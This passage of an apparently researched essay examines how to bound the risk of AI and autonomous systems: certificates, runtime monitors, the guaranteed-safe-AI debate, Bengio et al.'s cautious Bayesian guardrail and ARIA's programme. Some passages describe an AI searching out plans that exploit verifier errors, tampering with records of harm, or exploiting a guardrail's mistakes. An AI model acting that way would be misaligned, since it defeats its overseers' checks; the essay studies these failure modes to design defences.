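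Nuclear power gives a less clear result. The US government's *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. By the end of 2011, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, and accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima had melted five cores, or one per 2,900 reactor-years. The study's rate implies about 0.7 accidents over that time, and a 4% chance of three or more. But the study analysed two American reactors, and Chernobyl had a very different design. The US alone has had one such accident in roughly 4,000 reactor-years, and the study's rate implies about an 18% chance of at least one in that time.

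At Fukushima, the main problem was distribution-modelling error. The plant's owner had prepared for a tsunami of about 6 metres, but the one that hit was about 14 metres high. The wave disabled the cooling of three reactors, so analysing each reactor separately would also have missed how likely they were to fail together.

There seems to be no published case of anyone predicting a driverless fleet's crash rate by simulation and then checking the prediction against the fleet's record. The simulation test that Liu and colleagues propose would produce such predictions before deployment, but the free software they tested does not run a large commercial fleet. Waymo's researchers came closer by reconstructing fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and putting the company's software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash,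 and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The later 95% reduction in serious crashes fits this result but does not really test it. The reconstructions contained only crashes that humans had caused, so they could not include any that only a computer would cause.

OpenAI's forecasts of its language models' misbehaviour come closest to a proper test of an AI system. Simulation error caused most of the largest mistakes in those forecasts.

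### Why certificates expire

Even an accurate bound goes out of date as the environment changes. In the earlier warehouse example, the robot's overall risk exceeds 1 in 10,000 once books make up more than 11% of the stock. If their share starts at 5% and grows by one percentage point a month, the certificate becomes false in the seventh month, even though the robot itself has not changed.

He and colleagues recommend retraining the environment model on new data when this happens. They expect most parts of the environment to change slowly enough that occasional retraining is sufficient. Waymo's experience gives this some support. Its rate of injury crashes was 80% below the human rate after 7.1 million miles and 82% below after 271 million, despite several new cities and many new versions of the software.

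Software updates are harder to handle because each one requires a new proof. He et al. suggest importance sampling to save time, but they know of no effective solution in practical use. Physical trials of the old software measured the gap between simulation and reality, and faster simulation would not replace those trials.

Operating records have the same problem. Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions, because dividing them would leave too few crashes to analyse. Data from shorter periods can establish little. In Teoh and colleagues' figures, Waymo's crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, but with only 16 and 47 crashes in those years, the 95% interval for the change runs from a 62% fall to a 19% rise. At five miles per drive, Waymo's whole fleet needs almost two months to complete the 6 million drives that the zero-failure rule requires, so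 a version that the company replaces sooner cannot be certified from its own record.

Some researchers, cited in the study of operational data, try to carry evidence over from one version to the next by assuming that the new version is an improvement. This assumption needs its own probability. If an assessor is 95% confident in the old version and 98% confident that the update did not make it worse, the confidence in the new version is at least 93%. After ten such updates without new evidence, the guaranteed minimum falls to 75%.

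### Monitors that check the assumptions

A runtime monitor watches for signs that an assumption behind the certificate no longer holds, and tells the system to stop or hand over control. If the system can always do this safely, then

risk in use ≤ risk while the assumptions hold + P(an assumption fails and the monitor misses it)

The warehouse owner could monitor the stock by having somebody pick 100 items at random every day and raise the alarm if at least 11 are books. If books still make up 5% of the stock, this check gives a false alarm 1.1% of the time, or about four times a year. If their share has jumped to 20%, it misses the change 0.6% of the time. At 12%, where the certificate has just become false, it misses about a third of the time. With 1,000 items and an alarm at 85 books, the rate of false alarms when books make up 5% of the stock and the rate of misses when they make up 12%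 both fall below 1 in 1,000. Detecting the change from the robot's failures would take tens of thousands of stows.

Cars need better monitors. Suppose the certificate assumes that no glare blinds the cameras, but glare does so on 1% of drives and always causes a crash unless the monitor detects it. To keep missed cases below 5 × 10⁻⁷ per drive, the monitor can miss at most 1 in 20,000 episodes of glare. Engineers could establish this by observing about 60,000 episodes with no miss, which is much easier than observing 6 million drives. They would need a separate monitor for every other assumption, such as those about fog and unfamiliar road markings.

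Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90% of self-driving cars' crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A monitor that looks only for unusual conditions would have given no warning of these crashes.

A monitor's error rates can also be misleading. The operational-data study gives an invented example in which a car's safety monitor makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two misses, so it is right 99.992% of the time. But if it makes ten decisions a second, they take only 83 minutes, so the car brakes needlessly about every 42 minutes and misses a danger just as often. If only ten of the decisions involved real danger, the monitor missed a fifth of them.

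Measuring these rates on the road is difficult because the monitor changes what happens next. When it wrongly lets the car continue, the danger appears in the record, but when it makes the car brake and nothing happens, the record doesn't show whether braking prevented a crash or there was never any danger. The study reconstructs what would have happened without the braking, which requires simulating the car and everyone around it. The false-alarm rate estimated from real driving records therefore includes the simulator's errors.

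## Arguments about whether model error can be bounded

Every bound so far depends on data about the conditions a system will meet, or on an assumption about how much those conditions can differ from the data. Suppose an AI agent orders and distributes a country's medicines. A certificate would have to cover new diseases, factory fires, changes in the law, and how doctors and drug makers adapt to the agent. Past records can't show how often these will cause trouble, because no such agent has ever been in charge. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can bound a model's error in such an open-ended setting, and much of the dispute concerns Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal for guaranteed safe AI.

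### Proofs about models

Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes the main objections and answers them. One critic, Andrew Dickson, argued in 2024 that a proof can cover only a simplified and uncertain description of the world. Dickson gives the example of the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Its engineers formally proved that the onboard software would run as designed, but the proof did not cover the landing itself, or even the possibility of a defective transistor in the computer.

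Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who develops software-testing tools, makes a related objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds argues that a proof relative to a world model leaves the problem unsolved, having only "moved it around a bit", because somebody must still show that the model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather ask directly which threats matter and why they would or wouldn't cause harm.

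Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. This is the idea behind sound abstractions, and it answers the complaint that models are simplified. But somebody still has to justify the model's limits, as with the gripper's motor. In Ammann's own example, Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulator that used three extra springs to represent the soft rubber on the bat. The simulator was good enough for the robot to beat most people, but Ammann acknowledges that nobody certified a limit on the simplification's error.

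Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a guarantee can include uncertainty about the model. Suppose engineers are 99% confident that one of their models of the medicine supply is right, and every model gives at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious shortage each year. If they assume that a shortage is certain when all the models are wrong, the bound is about 1%, or 100 times the models' figure. To certify a bound of 1 in 1,000, they would have to argue that the chance of a shortage is below 9% even if every model is wrong. The guarantee would then depend on the 1% and the 9%, which the engineers cannot check against any dataset.

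Tom Dietterich, another critic whom Ammann quotes, says that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because the proof would need "perfect epistemic uncertainty quantification", an exact measure of what the modellers don't know. Overestimating the uncertainty would also give a valid bound, so the measure need not be exact. But modellers can't tell whether they have overestimated the chance of events that nobody has thought of.

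Dickson also objects that a proof needs detailed data about the starting state of the world, which nobody can collect. Ammann replies that only exact predictions need such data, and that a model can allow for a range of starting states. This works as long as the range stays narrow. If errors double every day, a quantity known at first to within 0.1% is uncertain by about 100% after ten days. Ammann accepts this limit and recommends the approach for problems such as managing electrical grids, where the science is solid and chaotic behaviour does not dominate.

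### Modelling people

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both understandable and highly accurate. They suggest giving the verifier a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring a proof that the system is safe whichever one occurs.

The set needs evidence, just as the assumed limits on other drivers' behaviour did. The engineers can't avoid this by including everything a doctor could do. A doctor could ignore every warning and prescribe a fatal dose, so no system that supplies medicines could pass under that assumption.

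Large groups can be easier to predict than individuals. If each of a million people independently has a 1% chance of needing a drug this month, about 10,000 will need it, and a stock of 10,500 has only about a 3 in 10 million chance of running out. But during an epidemic or after a rumour of a shortage, people's needs and purchases are no longer independent, and the calculation fails. Ammann considers the approach less suitable for problems that depend on individual actions, unless those actions average out in this way. Ammann also considers it unpromising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended, and this excludes much of what language models do.

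### Known physics

Steve Omohundro, who has proposed provably safe systems with Max Tegmark, argues that physicists already know the fundamental laws that govern everyday life. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an ambitious way to use this knowledge, in which engineers would prove that their world model is a sound abstraction of those laws and that the AI system never creates conditions in which the laws are uncertain.

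Such a proof would remove doubt about the laws, but engineers would still need to know the range of starting states and do the calculation. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that this would take immense computing power. They suggest building models in layers, just as scientists treat a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms. Each layer would need its own bound on what it leaves out.

One test case is Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal that machines that make DNA should have to prove that their products are safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds says that this would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Ammann replies that engineers can ask the narrower question of whether any viral protein can help the virus through the outer membrane of a human cell. They would check each viral protein against each human membrane protein, modelling a patch of membrane with a radius of about 100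 nanometres. If no pair lets the virus in, the virus can't infect people. Because the test is cautious, it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

The narrower question is much easier to answer, but answering it still requires very accurate predictions. If a virus has 10 proteins and there are 3,000 human proteins to check, there are 30,000 pairs. With a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly clearing each pair, the chance of at least one mistake could be as high as 3%. The test also covers only infection of humans, but DNA can encode toxins and crop diseases too.

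Dalrymple believes that computers can calculate sound bounds in finite time, even for continuous models, but that the bounds may be too loose to justify using the system. If so, the developers would keep the system switched off, which would waste their work but harm nobody. This is a good defence of the method's safety, but the method would be of little use if it never approved a system. The bounds would also be sound only relative to the model, so they don't answer Hatfield-Dodds's objection.

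### What a capable AI implies about models

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit so that others can check them. This is convincing, although stating an assumption doesn't make it more likely to be true. They add that if nobody can model the world well enough to show that a system meets its specification, then presumably nobody can ensure this by any other method. This claim is too strong, because the 30,000 failure-free stows in the warehouse example bound the robot's risk without any model of boxes or bins. That bound assumes only that future stows resemble past ones, though in an open world even that may be false.

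Proponents' boldest reply is that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would need an accurate understanding of the world, so accurate world models must be possible. But such an AI needs to understand only what matters for its own plan and can correct mistakes along the way, while a verifier has to predict the effects of any plan the AI might propose. The verifier may also need far more accuracy, because a dangerous plan with a 50% chance of success is already intolerable, but a safety certificate may have to be right to within one in a million. The AI's knowledge may also be spread through a neural network that nobody can interpret. And a system can cause accidents without an accurate understanding of the world, as a self-driving car does when it fails to detect a pedestrian.

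A capable AI also makes model errors more dangerous, because it can search for plans that exploit them. Suppose that one in a million of the plans that pass verification is harmful. An AI that picks an approved plan at random will almost never pick a harmful one, but an AI that looks for harmful plans could find about ten among 10 million. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the proposed solution is unique, so that the AI can only give that solution or decline to answer. Few practical tasks have only one solution, so Ammann also suggests limiting how much choice the AI has. If it can choose among 1,024 approved plans, the chance that at least one is harmful is at most about 1 in 1,000.

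Another suggestion is to verify only a short period. In the "black-box simplex" design that Ammann describes, an advanced controller stays in charge only while the verifier can show that a simpler backup could still bring the system to safety a couple of steps later. This works well when damage appears quickly and the backup can prevent it. But the medicine agent's mistakes might cause a shortage only months later, when no backup could replace the missing stock in time.

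### A bound when the true theory is unknown

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) try to bound the risk without assuming that anyone knows the right world model. They compare the problem to consulting a committee of experts with different theories, one of which is right, though nobody knows which. If only the expert who is right expects harm, averaging the committee's predictions will hide the danger. It is safer to act only if even the most worried credible expert considers the risk low. The paper defines mathematically which experts count as credible.

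The theories form a list, which may be infinite. Each theory gives probabilities for everything the system could observe, and for harm if it takes a particular action. Theory i starts with a prior weight P(i), and Bayes' rule updates it as data arrive:

P(i given the data) ∝ P(i) × P(the data according to theory i)

The updated weight is called the posterior. In the simplest case, the observations are independent and come from one fixed distribution. Bengio and colleagues define the cautious theory as the one with the largest value of

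posterior × predicted probability of harm

The cautious theory is the one with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. After enough data, its predicted risk is provably at least as high as the true risk, because the true theory eventually has the largest posterior, and another theory can then have a larger product only by predicting more harm. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough, so a developer can't tell when the guarantee begins.

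An agent's own actions affect what it observes, so its data are not independent. For this case, Bengio and colleagues use the fact that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior weight. This is Ville's inequality again, with 1/posterior in place of the gambler's wealth. The method then works as follows:

1. Rank the theories by their posteriors, highest first.
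2. Keep each theory whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it.
3. Take the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory predicts.

If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory always stays in the set. The true probability of harm is then never higher than the result of step 3, whatever action the agent considers. The proof is that the true theory's posterior is at least δ times its prior weight, which is more than α, and no combined posterior can exceed 1.

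The warehouse robot can illustrate the cost. Suppose the true theory is that it almost never fails, while a rival theory with the same prior weight has it failing on 1 item in 10,000. Each failure-free stow makes the rival slightly less credible. At 95% confidence, and if any other theories drop out sooner, the rival leaves the set after this many stows:

| Prior weight of the true theory | Failure-free stows needed |
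|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 37,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99,000 |
| 1 in a million | 168,000 |
| 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ | 2.3 million |

Simple counting needs only 30,000 stows, but it cannot connect different situations as a theory can. For example, a theory of friction tested on boxes also makes predictions about a product the robot has never handled. An open-world guarantee needs this kind of reasoning. The table also shows that a very small prior weight is workable, because the number of stows needed grows only logarithmically as the weight shrinks.

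The theorem gives no bound if the true theory is missing from the list, and so has a prior weight of zero. With independent data, the posterior then concentrates on the theories with the lowest relative entropy from the truth. Those theories can still greatly underestimate the risk of rare failures. In an earlier example, a relative entropy of 0.007 was compatible with a crash risk 2,000 times higher than the modelled one. Even if the true theory is on the list, nobody knows which one it is, so developers can check that α is small enough only if they can defend a minimum for the true theory's prior weight. Hatfield-Dodds's objection therefore still applies, though developers now have to justify a list of theories instead of a single model.

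Bengio and colleagues tested their method in a simulated game. On each turn, an agent picks one of ten options and receives a partly random reward. The average rewards depend on a hidden string of ten zeros and ones. Each of the 1,024 possible strings is a theory, and all have equal prior weight. If a reward is too high, the game explodes and the episode ends, so seeking high rewards is risky. A guardrail blocks every option whose estimated chance of an explosion is above a cutoff. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 turns with each guardrail.

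The guardrail rejected almost every option when α was close to 0, which kept both explosions and rewards low, and rejected few options when α was close to 1, so the game often exploded. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that averages the theories' predictions. For 95% confidence, the theorem requires α to be below about 1 in 20,000, which is in the overcautious range.

For larger values of α, the estimate was at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theorem guarantees, but the overestimates came mostly from the less dangerous options. When an option had a 50% chance of causing an explosion, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated that risk. Even a guardrail that knew the true theory often allowed an explosion when the cutoff was 10%, because 25 turns with a 10% risk each give a 93% chance of an explosion.

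The method might also stop an AI from tampering with records of harm. Suppose one theory predicts actual harm, another predicts recorded harm, and they otherwise agree. No data can distinguish them until a record is wrong, so a small enough α keeps both in the set. If the theory of actual harm classes tampering as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt. If that attempt succeeds, later data will favour the wrong theory.

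A computer can easily go through 1,024 theories, but it can't go through every theory of a country's medicine supply. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to estimate the posteriors and find cautious theories. They leave open how to correct for the networks' mistakes, which an agent might learn to exploit.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

All these replies assume that the argument for safety contains no mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, this is the risk if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

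P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

This is about 1,000 times the reported risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw, so a smaller reported figure would barely lower the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. Replacing 10⁻⁹ with 10⁻⁴⁰ in the formula lowers the total only from 1.001 to 1.000 in a million.

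The result is a degree of belief, not a failure rate. In this example, the true risk is either about one in a billion or about one in a thousand, and the formula averages the two. In a fleet of identical cars, a flaw in the argument would affect every car at once.

Ord and colleagues give evidence that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is optimistic. Journals retract only about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but according to one statistical model, they would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal's papers were checked as closely as those in the leading journals. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. Most such errors would not overturn a safety argument, and engineers may check a certificate more carefully than a journal checks a paper. Still, nobody has shown that safety arguments are wrong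 less than 1 time in 1,000.

With a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, even a certified risk of zero meets the earlier thresholds only if the system would be fairly safe anyway:

| System | Threshold | Highest acceptable risk if the argument is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot | 10⁻⁴ per item | 1 in 10 |
| Self-driving car | 5 × 10⁻⁷ per drive | 1 in 2,000 |
| Aircraft | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | 1 in a million |

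The warehouse robot passes this test easily if damage is the only failure that counts, because the real robot damages 0.24% of items. An aircraft certificate needs strong evidence from other sources, such as the records of similar aircraft. For the medicine agent, nobody has a good estimate of the number in the last column.

One might object that a flaw could also mean the true risk is lower than reported. Ord and colleagues accept this for ordinary risks, but if the reported risk is one in a billion, the true risk can be much higher and only very slightly lower.

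A second, independent argument can help a lot. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million, and the total risk in the example falls to about 2 in a billion. But if the same mistake has a 1 in 10,000 chance of undermining both, the total risk is about 1 in 10 million. A second proof therefore adds little if it uses the same traffic model as the first.

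Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in an argument's background theory, its model of the problem, and its calculations. If these errors have probabilities of 0.01%, 1% and 0.1% respectively, the whole argument has about a 1.1% chance of being flawed, and a perfect proof checker would reduce this only to about 1%.

### Doubt in safety cases

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to present a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers often draw it as a diagram linking each claim to its evidence. Some add a separate confidence argument, which explains why the evidence is trustworthy. They may also list defeaters, or reasons a step could be wrong, and record whether evidence has resolved each one or some doubt remains. For the warehouse robot, one defeater is that the stock list may be out of date, and daily stock checks could resolve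 it.

Some engineers also put numbers on their doubt. If they are 1 − x confident that a system's risk is at most y, then the probability of failure is at most

x + y − xy

The formula of Ord and colleagues gives a worst-case bound on risk if we assume that the system is certain to fail when the safety argument is wrong. If we are 95% confident in an argument for a risk of 10⁻⁴, the bound is about 5%. This bound is usually far too pessimistic, but tightening it requires evidence about what happens when the argument is wrong.

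Engineers can add up doubts if they express them as numbers. Twenty steps with a 1% doubt each could leave a total doubt of up to 20%, which reviewers might miss if they read twenty assurances that each step is very likely correct. But the percentages are usually expert judgements, and a precise total can hide how uncertain they are. A list of defeaters (specific reasons for doubt) avoids this false precision. Neither method records doubts that nobody has thought of, so engineers should keep some doubt even after answering every defeater.

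### The Safeguarded AI programme

A £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), launched by Dalrymple, set out to test the proposal for guaranteed safe AI in practice. It aimed to show that AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Nine teams received funding to develop methods to provide these guarantees, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

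The plan has since changed. In a November 2025 interview published by ARIA (2025), Dalrymple explained why the agency had cancelled a competition to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple had come to expect ordinary AI progress to supply many of the needed abilities soon, and thought the competition would probably end without a winner. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to tools for modelling and proof. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that the agency then dropped a planned second round of projects on systems that combine software with physical processes, though the first-round projects will run to completion.

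Cybersecurity is the new priority, with £22 million for eight projects. ARIA's call for proposals (2026) describes the goal as mathematical proof that a system's behaviour stays within its specification. Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026 that the direction changed because AI had advanced faster than expected and because international agreement to let powerful AI act only through a verified "gatekeeper" had become less likely.

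Neither reason implies that bounding model error proved impossible, but the programme has postponed much of the work that would have tested whether it can be done. Software follows known rules, so proofs about it avoid most of the critics' objections, and Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software. There is already good evidence that such proofs help. Ammann cites a US military research programme whose verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

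One first-round team is working on a real version of the medicine example. It has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved. ARIA reports this progress but gives no measured bound on the risk of any system in use. Ammann still plans to include physical systems as the tools mature. In fields such as climate science and epidemiology, according to the plan, proofs may have to establish that a model is consistent instead of correct. This is a partial concession to the critics, because a consistent model can still be wrong about the world. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and Ammann has not yet decided whether to fund another round of applications before then.
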